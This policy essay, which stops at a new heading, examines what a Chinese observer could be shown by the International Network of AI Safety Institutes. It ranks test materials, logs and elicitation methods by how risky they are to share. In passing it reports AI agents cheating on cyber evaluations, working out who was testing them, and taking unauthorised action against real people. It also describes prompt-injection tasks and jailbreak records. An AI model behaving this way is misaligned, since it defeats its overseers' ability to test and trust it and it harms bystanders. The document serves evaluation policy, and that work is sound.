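Nuclear officials distinguish safety (preventing accidents) from security (preventing theft, sabotage and illegal transfers of material). Knowledge of how to make weapons is separate from both and much more closely guarded. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States all have nuclear weapons, and all five joined the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP) because its members compared power reactors and had no need to discuss warheads.

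Governments handle more sensitive subjects through other channels. In 2004 the US Department of Energy and the China Atomic Energy Authority agreed on a process, also involving the IAEA, for cooperating on non-proliferation, security and counter-terrorism (U.S. Department of Energy, *Secretary Abraham and Chairman of China Atomic Energy Authority Agree to Increase*, 2004). INRA's nine members discuss security as well as safety, and China is not among them, but the group's age and informality may explain its closed membership just as well.

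India's treatment at the NEA shows the distinction more clearly, because the agency gives it more access on safety than on subjects closer to weapons. India has nuclear weapons and has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Yet it is a Participant in the agency's two committees on safety and regulation, having accepted those places in 2018 and 2019. In other NEA bodies, its experts may attend only selected meetings, under conditions that refer to uses in Indian facilities under international inspection. These conditions follow the terms of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict exports of nuclear technology.

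Safety and security information overlap. An analysis of which pumps and power supplies are essential to a reactor also shows a saboteur what to attack. Regulators can restrict particular documents while continuing to discuss the subject.

### Whether AI tests can be divided in the same way

Nuclear regulators can share safety information without sharing weapons knowledge partly because a power reactor and a warhead are different machines. A foreign regulator that learns whether a reactor's cooling pumps will start in an emergency is no closer to building a weapon. General-purpose AI models lack this separation, since a model that can find software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

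One test can therefore serve both purposes. If evaluators measure how often a model breaks into a simulated computer network, they can use the score to decide what safeguards it needs before release. An intelligence service can use the same score to choose a model for real attacks, and the prompts and software tools behind a high score may be close to a working method. It is also hard to split the two purposes between institutions, as governments do with reactors and warheads, because several of the Network's institutes test for both ordinary failures and national security risks.

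Some kinds of test are still much easier to share than others.

| What the test measures | Value to a foreign military or intelligence service | What members could share on the nuclear pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in different languages | Low | Methods, questions and results |
| Whether a model deceives users or evades supervision | Moderate, since the results expose a model's weaknesses | Methods and general findings; secret questions stay with their authors |
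| Ability to break into computer systems | High | Broad principles for designing and reporting the test |
| Ability to help someone make a biological or chemical weapon | High | Broad principles for designing and reporting the test |

Members could also divide a single test into parts, much as MDEP's members published a conclusion while restricting the data behind it. The Canadian institute has proposed something similar for the Network, in which methods would be open and dangerous test data would be secret. This approach suits rules on stating a test's purpose or reporting uncertainty, but it suits elicitation less well because the method itself can be dangerous.

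Another possibility is to share only conclusions. The American, British and Chinese regulators each assessed the AP1000 separately and could compare their findings because all three had examined the same design. AI evaluators could do something similar with a model they can all run, each using its own secret questions. Chinese evaluators could not do this with an unreleased American model, because they would have no results of their own to compare.

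Even a conclusion shared without its supporting evidence can be sensitive. When a nuclear regulator tells its counterparts that a valve in a shared reactor design is unreliable, they can repair the valve. But an evaluator that tells a foreign government that an unreleased model is exceptionally good at breaking into networks also reveals which model is most worth stealing.

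## Meetings and documents a Chinese observer could receive

Whether a Chinese observer could learn which unreleased model is best at breaking into computer networks would depend more on the sessions it attended and the papers it received than on the name of its status. The bodies described so far control access to both in different ways.

| Body and status | Attendance | Speech and votes | Papers |
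|---|---|---|---|
| ICH, ordinary observer | Assembly meetings | No vote | Agendas, reports and work plans are public; early drafts only through an expert in a working group |
| OECD, Invitee | Meetings or items named in the invitation | Speaks if the chair allows it; no part in decisions | Probably those for open items |
| OECD, Participant | All meetings except confidential items | Speaks and proposes items; no part in decisions | Probably those for open items |
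| OECD, Associate | Nearly all meetings | Same as a member | Most of what members see |
| FSB, non-member in a regional group | Its regional group; the Plenary by invitation | Speaks in the group and may co-chair it; no part in Plenary decisions | Plenary documents up to 14 days after the meeting, unless members object |
| FATF, observer | Plenary meetings | No part in decisions | No right to other countries' case files |
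| Nuclear design programme (MDEP), member | Programme meetings and its own design groups | Full part | General library and its own groups' restricted files |

At the ICH, an observer needs the Management Committee's approval before it can appoint an expert to a working group, according to Pink Sheet's *Argentina, Israel, Jordan And Saudi Arabia Join ICH As Observers* (2019).

Most of these bodies restrict access by individual agenda item or document. The Network could do the same, but its members would first have to sort their meetings and papers by how much harm a leak could do.

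### Four objections to sharing

The most technical objection is contamination, which is what evaluators call it when a developer trains its model on leaked test questions. If the test measures dangerous abilities, the developer could train the model to fail it. A leak to a company in California would spoil the test as much as a leak to one in Hangzhou.

Another objection is that test records expose a model's weaknesses. Evaluators look for jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Anyone who reads the record of a successful jailbreak can repeat it until the developer fixes the flaw.

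Members would also worry about sharing information that developers gave them in confidence. Companies often give government institutes access to models and technical information voluntarily. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warns that companies may stop doing so if an institute shares their information too widely, which would also hurt cooperation on standards. This harm could occur without a leak if companies expect one.

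Finally, members could help a rival's weapons work if its military or intelligence service used dangerous test material directly, or used the evaluators' methods to get stronger performance from its own models. Thurnherr notes that leaked results could also steer competitors towards research they had not thought promising.

Concerns about leaks, jailbreak records and companies' trust arise with any new participant, and sometimes among existing members. The objection about weapons work depends much more on the participant being Chinese.

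### The Network's meetings

The Network's members planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026 as well as alongside machine learning conferences. Researchers from any country can register for such conferences and, if they get a visa, hear members' staff present finished work. For example, UK AISI's list of posts, *Updates on AISI's work*, includes an announcement of the research it would present at the San Diego conference.

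At a public workshop, a Chinese observer would therefore hear work that the speakers had already decided to publish. It could ask the speakers questions but would have no more influence than anyone else in the audience. None of the four objections is very strong here. Formal status would add little except a regular invitation.

Sessions with industry and civil society offer more. UK AISI reports that members in Seoul demonstrated evaluation tools, discussed problems they had encountered when testing AI agents, and planned future guidance. It does not say which of these discussions included outsiders.

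Outsiders influenced the agenda in San Diego. UK AISI attributes the five open questions published afterwards to discussions between members and the AI industry. Members then wrote papers on three of them: Singapore on testing whole AI systems, Canada on sharing information, and France on what evaluators should prioritise when money and time are short. A Chinese observer could raise questions in the same way. One could be about testing models in Chinese, since members already agree that evaluations should consider different languages and cultures.

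The main objection to such sessions is that they would breach developers' confidence. A company might say less about a failed safeguard with a Chinese official in the room. A chair could close company presentations to the observer and admit them to the general discussion, but companies would then probably save their most useful remarks for the closed part.

In members-only technical sessions, evaluators can compare unpublished results and methods that failed. Public accounts do not mention outsiders at these sessions, but they rarely describe individual sessions. UK AISI's posts give some idea of what an observer might hear. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent in an isolated test environment had identified the organisation testing it, inferred who a human operator was and reconstructed part of the organisation's research timeline. In July it reported that models had cheated in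 all its cyber capability evaluations.

Both findings are now public, so an observer who had heard them in a closed session would have learned them some weeks or months early. The greater risk comes from details that evaluators never publish, such as the exact prompts or the name of an unreleased model. A specialist can also let such details slip when answering a question, and this is harder to prevent in conversation than in a paper. All four objections could therefore arise within an hour. The OECD's method of closing confidential items works when the chair knows beforehand which items are sensitive. The Network would do better to hold separate technical sessions for observers, using slides that members have already cleared.

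In planning sessions, members choose topics, decide who will write the next guidance and discuss who may attend. An observer would learn where members think their testing is weak, and could influence the programme before drafting began. The public accounts do not mention outsiders in these sessions either.

Planning involves few technical secrets, so the security objections to including a Chinese observer are fairly weak, but the political objections are strong. In July 2026, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Members could hardly plan such work, or discuss China's own status, with a Chinese official present. They could instead let the observer propose topics in writing and send it the agreed work plan, without admitting it to the discussions.

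### Selective disclosure

The Canadian institute, which calls for open methods and secret test data, has made the fullest public case of any member for sharing some documents and withholding others. In Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the institute asks evaluators to explain at least the purpose of a test, its method, the model and settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest.

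It calls the exceptions "selective disclosure". Besides dangerous data and the details of successful attacks on safeguards, they include test questions on which developers could train. How much evaluators share should also depend on the audience:

- the public should get enough to understand the results without learning how to misuse a model;
- trusted actors, such as governments and designated evaluation networks, may get more sensitive information under suitable controls;
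- developers may need full details of a flaw in order to fix it.

A Chinese observer would not fit easily into any of these groups. The institute names the Network's members among the bodies that could securely receive jailbreak records, but an observer would take part in the same Network without having the members' trust. If members treated it as part of the public, it would get only papers it could already download. If they treated it as a trusted actor, it could get some of their most sensitive records. Members would need a level of access between the two for material they expect to publish but have not yet published.

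Thurnherr similarly sorted information by what the British and American institutes could share with the rest of the Network. She proposed that they share standards, general software and lessons about running an institute by default, and decide case by case on preliminary research, detailed test methods and results for models already released. They would keep results for unreleased models and companies' proprietary information out of the Network, though they might share them with particular allies. These terms were for existing members, so a Chinese observer could hardly expect better ones.

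### Ranking the documents

The table gives rough judgements of how strong each objection would be if members shared a document with a Chinese observer.

| Document | Leaked tests | Exposed weaknesses | Developer's confidence | Rival's weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | None | None | None | None |
| Drafts of guidance | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak, but moderate for guidance on agents |
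| Minutes | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Evaluation software | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak for general tools, strong for attack tools |
| Aggregate results | None | Weak | Moderate | Weak |
| Unpublished results on named models | Moderate | Strong | Strong | Strong for cyber and biology |
| Held-out test sets | Strong | Weak | Weak | Moderate |
| Hazardous test material | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

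**Published guidance.** The July 2026 guidance is public. It does not cover AI agents or studies of harmful assistance, but members refer readers to public work on both, including an agent-testing protocol from METR, an American research non-profit. A Chinese evaluator can therefore study much of the method, even for sensitive kinds of test. An observer would gain only the chance to ask the authors what they meant.

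**Drafts.** NIST took public comments on a draft of its own until 31 March 2026, and the Network's members later built on that draft, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). Chinese institutions could therefore read and comment on an important source for the Network's text without any status in the Network. The British and Australian announcements of the July guidance mention no comment period for the Network's own draft.

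An observer that received a draft in time could influence definitions and recommendations. Sharing the text carries little risk if members plan to publish it. Sharing margin comments and worked examples is riskier, because a contributor may illustrate a point with an unpublished case. Members could circulate a clean copy, but the observer would then not see the reasons for the wording.

**Minutes.** After the San Diego meeting, UK AISI reported that attendees had not agreed how flexible report templates should be, but did not say who took which side. Full minutes might name them, and might also mention an incident that a company had not made public. A foreign ministry could use the names to pressure undecided members. Members could protect themselves by giving the observer a summary without names, but the observer would then find it harder to tell whose objection it had to answer.

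Much of the evaluation software is public too. UK AISI released its testing framework, Inspect, in April 2024 and dozens of ready-made tests that November. In June 2026 it released parts of the software behind its own evaluations as an *Engineering Playbook*. In their guidance, the Network's members recommend Inspect and Moonshot, a Singaporean framework, partly because shared software makes results easier to repeat.

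Members should still withhold attack tools built for particular tests and the security settings of their testing platforms. The settings would help an intruder of any nationality. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that it had tightened security for its frontier evaluations but still had work to do.

Members could share results in aggregate or without the models' names. This works badly when only a few models are close to the frontier. On UK AISI's hardest cyber tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Even without names, anyone who follows the industry could guess the top two.

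Members could give a range instead of a score. This would lose less information than it seems to, because a single score is already uncertain. In the Canadian institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for its score runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

### Unpublished results on named models

UK AISI often publishes headline scores for named models. An observer would get new information from results for unreleased models and from logs, the detailed records of test runs.

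Under the July guidance, evaluators should keep complete logs of a model's inputs, outputs and interactions with the test environment, including any jailbreak methods they tried and the effects. Colleagues can use these records to check the work, but an attacker could use them as a description of the model's weaknesses, written to a common standard. The objections about exposed weaknesses and developers' confidence are therefore very strong for logs, even when the scores are public.

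Members already test Chinese models and publish the results. UK AISI (2026), for example, found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro had cyber abilities similar to those of a closed American model released five months earlier. A Chinese observer could reasonably ask to see unpublished findings about Chinese models, and it has a stronger case for seeing these before publication than any other test results.

The Canadian principle supports giving the details to the developer, however, and the observer might represent someone else. Members could report a flaw in DeepSeek's model directly to DeepSeek. Telling a Chinese government body as well would give it a way to attack the model's users around the world. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so it could fix the flaw in its next release but not in the copies people had already downloaded.

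### Why records of cyber tests have become more sensitive

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 the model succeeded 73% of the time at expert-level cyber tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Two years before these tests, UK AISI found that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. In these tasks, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data.

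The change was clearer in cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps that UK AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model averaged 16.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). It also completed "Cooling Tower", a range no model had finished before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten.

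These successes have strengthened the objection about weapons work, even though the format of the logs is the same. When a model fails early in an attack, its log mostly shows where it got stuck, but a log from a successful run contains a sequence of working steps, along with the model's mistakes and how it recovered from them. A foreign service could adapt the sequence to a similar network or use many such logs to train its own model.

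The simulated networks were much easier targets than many real ones because they had no active defenders and the model started with access to the network. UK AISI could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, so a log from these tests is not a ready-made plan for attacking a bank. But UK AISI is building simulated networks with active defences, and logs of successful attacks on those would be more useful to an attacker.

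The logs can also contain information about real victims. UK AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. Members would have to protect such victims' information from any outside observer.

Any classification would need frequent review. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. OECD committees review their Participants every two years, and at the 4.7-month rate the length would double about five times between reviews. A type of log that members considered safe to share when they admitted an observer could become dangerous to share well before the next review.

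### Secret questions and hazardous material

Held-out test sets should stay with the evaluators who use them. In the July guidance, members advise evaluators to explore a model's behavior with two to five questions, adjust the test using about 70–80% of the set, and keep the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final test. In a set of 200 questions, that final part would contain only 40 to 60, so even a small leak could ruin it.

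The Canadian institute warns that publishing part of a test set puts the rest at risk, because a developer could use the published questions to generate similar ones and train on those. Evaluators would therefore have to withhold a large proportion, though they still disagree about how much. The institute considers the Network's members well suited to keeping such sets. A Chinese observer that did not run the test would not need the questions.

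Even if evaluators don't share secret questions with another government, a developer may be able to record the questions when evaluators test a model on its servers. Current methods of outside testing protect evaluators' privacy poorly, according to the position paper *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025). Members can avoid this problem with Chinese open-weight models by running them on their own computers.

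The most sensitive material is detailed questions and answers about making biological or chemical weapons or attacking computer systems. Under the Canadian approach, evaluators may share it only in limited cases, after careful vetting, with people who need it for a legitimate purpose. An observer's ordinary work would not meet that condition.

The danger of sharing this material differs by subject. China has many biologists and chemists, so its government would probably learn little from most questions in those fields. The greater risk is that someone would steal the material or pass it on to a group without such experts. In cyber, a skilled intelligence service could use a new working attack immediately. Either risk is enough to rule out sharing the material with an observer.

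When a test contains secret questions or hazardous material, evaluators could share how they built and checked it, a general description of its contents and perhaps some invented examples. An observer could then judge whether the test was well designed, but could not repeat it. Evaluators need to check even a general description before sharing it, since capable AI agents may be able to reconstruct some of what it omits. In October 2026, UK AISI published a study of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information, and what this meant for controlling access to those tools.

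### What the limits would cost

Showing the questions only to the evaluators running a test would answer the objection about leaked tests, but outsiders could not then repeat the result. Members agreed in February 2026 that evaluations should in principle be repeatable. When evaluators have to share questions, they can add canary strings, unusual pieces of text that help them detect later whether a model was trained on the data. These strings help only after a leak, and a developer determined to cheat could delete them.

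Members could avoid exposing a model's weaknesses by waiting to share a flaw until the developer had fixed it, or by describing the type of attack without the prompts. Waiting would delay Chinese evaluators in learning about a flaw that might also affect Chinese models. It also does little to protect open-weight models, because users may keep running the flawed version for years.

To protect confidentiality, members would need a developer's consent before passing its information to an observer. The nuclear regulators' protocol doesn't formally require manufacturers' consent, but an AI institute that depends on voluntary access would probably have to ask the company. Companies could then block governments from sharing this information with each other, and most would probably do so where China was concerned. Members could still share broad ranges of results for models already on the market.

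To avoid helping a rival's weapons work, members would have to keep the observer out of sessions on cyber and biological testing and withhold the logs, prompts and attack tools. They would also have to review every agenda and paper in advance. Thurnherr notes that just working out what to share takes time and money. Preparing two versions of each document could take a small institute's staff away from testing.

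These limits would also reduce what members learned about Chinese testing for cyber and biological risks, the risks that worry them most. If Chinese evaluators never saw how members tested for these risks, Beijing would have little reason to reveal how its own evaluators did so.

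## Working groups and joint tests of AI models

An observer that attends meetings and reads cleared papers learns about a test after the members have finished it, while the experts in a working group are involved as they debate the tasks, find faults in the software and rewrite the scoring rules. The Network's clearest examples of working groups are the teams that run its joint testing exercises. Each team works on one project, like the nuclear regulators' groups on single reactor designs, so the exercises would suit the IAPS idea of trying out Chinese participants in temporary groups.

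### Why a place in a working group is worth more than a seat in the plenary

A working group gives its members drafts, methods, contacts and some control over the wording.

The Network's final reports are public, but only the people who did the work can check them against the data. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the third exercise, is inconsistent about the effect of temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the detailed analysis, Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F hardly changed, but the closing advice attributes the decline to Model F. The detailed analysis is probably right, because it gives figures, including a fall of about 39% in Model E's average score on one set of tasks between the lowest and highest settings. Outsiders can't check this against the logs, as members of the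 team could.

Reports also leave out most failed attempts. In the same exercise, AI models graded the work of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. The team's first instructions to the grading models described only ways to fail. The team found these hard to turn into scores, and some successful runs triggered failure flags, so it rewrote the instructions to define passes as well. Seah and colleagues cover this in a few lines, but participants who saw both versions and the runs that exposed the problem could avoid it in their own tests.

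The contacts made in joint testing last longer than any one test. Seah and colleagues list 70 contributors from nine members, and all seven Koreans and all four Kenyans among them had worked on the previous exercise. People who have translated tasks and argued about scores together know whom to ask when a result looks odd. A delegate who meets them once or twice a year at a plenary has less reason to ask and less chance of a frank answer.

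Members of a working group can also shape the final text. CAISI (2026), the American institute, wrote that the San Diego consensus reflected many of its own efforts, including its draft guidance on automated tests. CAISI has an interest in claiming influence, but members did build their July 2026 guidance on that draft. An observer in the plenary could comment on such a text, but only after others had chosen its definitions and structure.

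### The joint tests so far

The Network's members have published three joint testing exercises. The table leaves out a smaller cyber strand of the second one.

| Exercise | Models tested | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | United States, Britain and Singapore |
| Second, February 2025: safeguards in different languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia ran their own tests in one language each |
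| Third, July 2025: data leaks and fraud by agents | One closed model and one open-weight model | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore; France and Korea ran variations |
| Third, July 2025: cyber tasks by agents | Two openly released models | 119 hacking puzzles | Britain, the EU and Australia |

NIST described the pilot as a proof of concept meant to explore methodological questions, not to produce new safety results. One of its benchmarks consisted of grade-school mathematics problems. In the Americans' 14-language test, Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), a study of how members divided the work in all three exercises. The pilot report credits other members with "input" but does not name them.

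*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) dates the second exercise to 10 February 2025. Members translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks from English into nine languages. Singapore ran the models, an AI judge graded the answers, and people fluent in each language checked the grades. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards were slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10–15% of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. The judge disagreed with human reviewers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). Most results came from a single run, so small differences between languages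 mean little.

Britain led the cyber strand of that exercise, and France contributed its own cyber benchmark. Japan compared results in Japanese and English. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a common tool for analysing results helped members share expertise efficiently.

The Network reported on the third exercise at its July 2025 meeting in Vancouver. In some tasks in the strand on leaks and fraud, testers directly asked an agent to do something harmful. In others, they gave it an ordinary job but hid a malicious instruction in a file, or left out information it needed to do the job safely. The tools were simulated, so no agent could send real money or data. The closed model behaved safely in 33–57% of tasks, depending on the language, averaging about 46%. The open-weight model did so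 in 14–35%, averaging about 23%.

These rates partly measure competence. In English, agents failed to complete about 30% of the harmless tasks. Canada's analysts found that agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and concluded that this was because the models were worse at following them in Farsi. They expect safety in Farsi to fall as the models improve. The judges were also less reliable than in the second exercise. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, with the most disagreement in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

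In the cyber strand, agents tried to find a hidden string of text by solving hacking puzzles. On Intercode, the easier set, Model E succeeded in about 68% of attempts and Model F in 57%. On Cybench, a set of professional-level puzzles, they succeeded in about 10% and 8%. The choice of puzzles affected success rates far more than any setting the teams changed. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), produced almost no extra successes. The teams warn that this may not hold for more capable models.

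The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the cyber teams used its public code for Cybench. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no later Network exercise published by October 2026. Some members have continued testing in pairs. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) tested how agents leak data when nobody is attacking them, after the third exercise had shown that agents struggled to avoid such leaks. A member could presumably run a similar test with a Chinese evaluator without asking the Network to create a new status.

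### What a participant handles

Participants in these exercises worked with six kinds of material.

- **The test harness** is the software that gives the model its tasks, runs the tools it calls and records the results. Singapore used Moonshot, and the cyber teams of the third exercise used Inspect.
- **Task files** contain the prompts, the files an agent needs, the simulated tools and sometimes the answers. In the third exercise, members translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools.
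- **Model access** means either the model's weights or an account with a company that runs the model for the evaluators.
- **Transcripts** record what happened in each attempt. In the strand on leaks and fraud, they included the agent's reasoning before each use of a tool, the tool's response and the final answer.
- **Scoring materials** include the judge's instructions, guides for human reviewers and software that calculates the results.
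- **Elicitation settings** include the prompt, temperature, number of attempts, token limit and tools available to the agent.

Much of this was already public. The datasets from the second exercise are in Moonshot's public code repository, and anyone can download the open models. The least public items were France's own cyber benchmark and the full transcripts, which Seah and colleagues only excerpt.

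Few members did every part of the testing. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. They found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any exercise. Canada translated tasks, reviewed answers and wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. The reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than that of other members, and Canada may have chosen its role. Even so, full membership has not guaranteed direct access to the models under test.

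### A worked example

The Network could repeat the cyber strand of its third exercise with one Chinese institute as an observer. Members would probably prefer to start with a less sensitive subject, but this case shows what an observer would gain from the joint work itself, because the model, the puzzles and most of the software are already public.

| Step | Attends only | Runs the agreed public task set | Full working-group seat |
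|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tasks | Hears the choice in an open session | Receives the final list, with exact versions | Proposes tasks and sees rejected candidates, including members' private ones |
| Preparing the model and software | Learns which model members will test | Downloads the model and harness; receives the fixes needed to run them | Helps write and debug the software |
| Trial runs | Learns the final settings, probably on publication | Receives the final settings before the main runs | Sees each setting the teams tried and its effect |
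| Main runs | Sees nothing | Sees its own transcripts | Sees every team's transcripts |
| Scoring and analysis | Hears a summary | Scores its own runs and compares totals | Reads transcripts with the other teams and helps decide which results to exclude |
| Drafting and publication | Reads the report, or a cleared draft | Checks the passages on its own results | Helps write the report and can object to its wording |

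An observer that only attends meetings would learn little beyond what is later published. The published settings for the 2025 exercise were a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each puzzle, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and access to two programming tools. Learning these settings a few months early would help a Chinese institute only if it wanted to run the same test immediately.

An institute that ran the public task set would make 1,190 attempts per model, ten at each of the 119 puzzles. It would produce its own transcripts on its own computers and would not need to see anyone else's. Members would gain an independent repeat of their test, much as Japan and Australia showed in the second exercise whether a different computing environment changed the results. If the Chinese score looked wrong, members could rerun the same model on the same puzzles, but they could not do this for a private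 Chinese model.

This middle version would still need some technical discussion. In one Intercode puzzle, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. If the Chinese institute corrected the name and the members did not, their scores would differ, and neither side could tell why from the totals. In another puzzle, both agents failed all ten attempts. The team examined one failed run and found that the agent could not reach an online file that the team could open in an ordinary browser. A test computer in Beijing may reach different websites from one in London, so the two sides would have to compare such faults before comparing scores. They could keep a shared list of faulty tasks without exchanging transcripts.

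With a full seat, the Chinese institute would see how the agents behaved when the teams changed the agents' settings. When the teams removed one of the two programming tools, the agents usually worked around the loss, for instance by running the missing tool's commands from inside the other. They also used far more tokens. Without the Python tool, Model F used about 120 times as many on Intercode. Model E called the same tool with the same input at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its attempts, while Model F more often gave up. Evaluators can use these findings to decide whether a low score reflects a weak model or a bad set-up, and developers can use them to see what to fix in their agents.

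Publication also poses a problem if the open model came from a Chinese company, because a Chinese institute with a full seat would help decide how to describe the model's weaknesses. The 2025 report identified models only by letter, which spared companies some embarrassment, but the institutes that ran the models knew which was which. Members might reasonably give the Chinese institute a seat only for models from other countries, or let it attach a separate comment without the power to delay the report.

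Running the public task set would give the Chinese institute more direct access to a model than Canada or Kenya is recorded as having had. But it would have less influence on the design than Kenya, which wrote some of the tasks. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues call this arrangement "execution without design" and cite the EU AI Office's role in the third exercise as an example. They think participants in joint tests should have direct access to models and lead at least one part of the work. A Chinese institute could ask for the same, and would have a fair case if it had done as much work as a member.

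### The elicitation objection

The main security argument against a full seat concerns elicitation. In their 2024 paper for IAPS, Adan and colleagues named elicitation techniques among the details that institutes might withhold, because other countries could use them to build more powerful AI systems. The full argument has six premises:

1. A model tested with ordinary prompts and settings may do worse than it could, so evaluators have to work out how to get more from it.
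2. The Network's members know ways of doing this that they have not published.
3. Experts who take full part in a joint test learn these methods, because they cannot compare scores without knowing how each team obtained them.
4. The same methods help people who use a model for attacks, and companies that train or improve one.
5. A Chinese institute would pass what it learned to its government or to Chinese companies, or could not refuse if asked.
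6. The resulting harm would be greater than the benefit to members of working with the institute.

The 2025 exercise gives only modest support for the first premise. The cyber teams tried two sets of more elaborate instructions, and both slightly reduced average scores. Extra tokens hardly helped. But the models were weak by today's standards, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now refers evaluators to work by UK AISI that found higher success rates on cyber tasks when models had larger token budgets. Elicitation probably matters more as models become more capable, because poor elicitation can then miss more of their ability.

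The fourth premise holds for some methods better than others. Temperature affected Model E and Model F differently, probably because other settings limited how varied Model F's output could be. The best temperature for one model may therefore be useless for another, and a setting loses most of its value when a newer model replaces the old one. Knowing how to stop an agent from repeating a failed step, however, is useful for many models.

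The fifth premise depends heavily on which institution holds the seat. Defenders of Chinese participation can leave it unchallenged, and they usually dispute the second, third or fourth premise instead.

Much of the know-how for testing AI models is published. In their July guidance, Network members advise evaluators to refine prompts by hand or with another AI model, adjust how long the model reasons, and run several attempts at each question. They also link to UK AISI's longer description of its own approach. According to the points of agreement that UK AISI published in February 2026, reports should describe the elicitation behind each result. The American code for running Cybench is also public. A Chinese evaluator who read all this could run a competent test without meeting anyone from the Network.

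But the published material mostly covers how to search for good settings, with much less on what each search found. Under the guidance, evaluators should record every setting they try, which ones they reject, and why. Those records are the most useful product of elicitation, but an institute might publish only the final configuration. The guidance also leaves out the finer points of testing agents. The reply is also a weak argument for a full seat. If everything useful is already public, the Chinese institute doesn't need a seat to get it. If a seat would give the institute something more, that may include what the objectors fear. The reply does support the middle version in the example, where the institute receives only the final settings that members plan to publish anyway.

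**Chinese laboratories are already capable.** On this view, the methods would not help China much, so the fourth premise fails. A company that can train a model close to the frontier has strong commercial reasons to learn how to get the best from it, and probably knows more about prompting it than most government evaluators do. UK AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was only months behind an American model in cyber ability, which supports the reply.

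That finding is about a model, however, and does not show how good Chinese evaluators or intelligence officers are at elicitation. Those who gain from a leak could be a smaller company, or a military unit that uses an open-weight model and has nobody who can tune it, rather than DeepSeek's best engineers. A leak could still do harm if capabilities are nearly equal, because a few months' advantage in using models for attacks could matter more between close rivals than between distant ones.

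If Chinese laboratories really are as good, members could also learn from them, which is a stronger argument for an exchange than for one-sided disclosure. A Chinese institute that wanted a full seat could publish its own elicitation experiments on an open model, including the settings that failed, to show that it had something to offer. Members could repeat the experiments before deciding whether to share theirs. This would also answer part of the sixth premise, since the benefit to members would no longer be hypothetical.

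Members could keep the Chinese institute out of the cyber and biology groups, where elicitation is most dangerous. It would then not learn those methods, contrary to the third premise. The third exercise shows that this is practical, because its two strands had different leaders, tasks and software. An institute could have joined the work on data leaks without receiving any cyber transcripts.

The division controls the sharing of transcripts well but the sharing of general skills poorly. Agents in both strands had to plan, choose tools and recover from errors. The team testing leaks and fraud concluded that agents needed controls to stop them getting stuck in loops, and the same applies to an agent breaking into a network. Some subjects outside cyber and biology also carry risks. Some of the fraud tasks involved phishing, and France proposed measuring how often agents completed harmful requests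 rather than just accepting them. A group that improved its agents' performance on such tasks would be making them better at fraud.

Exclusion works better when the test doesn't use agents. In the language tests of the second exercise, members mostly needed accurate translations, clear scoring rules and reviewers who understood the local culture. The models answered single prompts from datasets that other organisations had already built. Some answers contained harmful instructions, but they came from open-weight models that anyone could prompt in the same way. The elicitation objection is therefore weak here, even against giving China a full seat.

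A Chinese institute could also help such a group test models in Mandarin and Cantonese. In the second exercise, Australia ran the independent test in Mandarin and Canada reviewed the Cantonese answers. In the third, both judges were stricter than human reviewers on Mandarin tasks, although they were more lenient in most languages. A Chinese team could help explain this difference.

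## Which Chinese organisation would hold the seat

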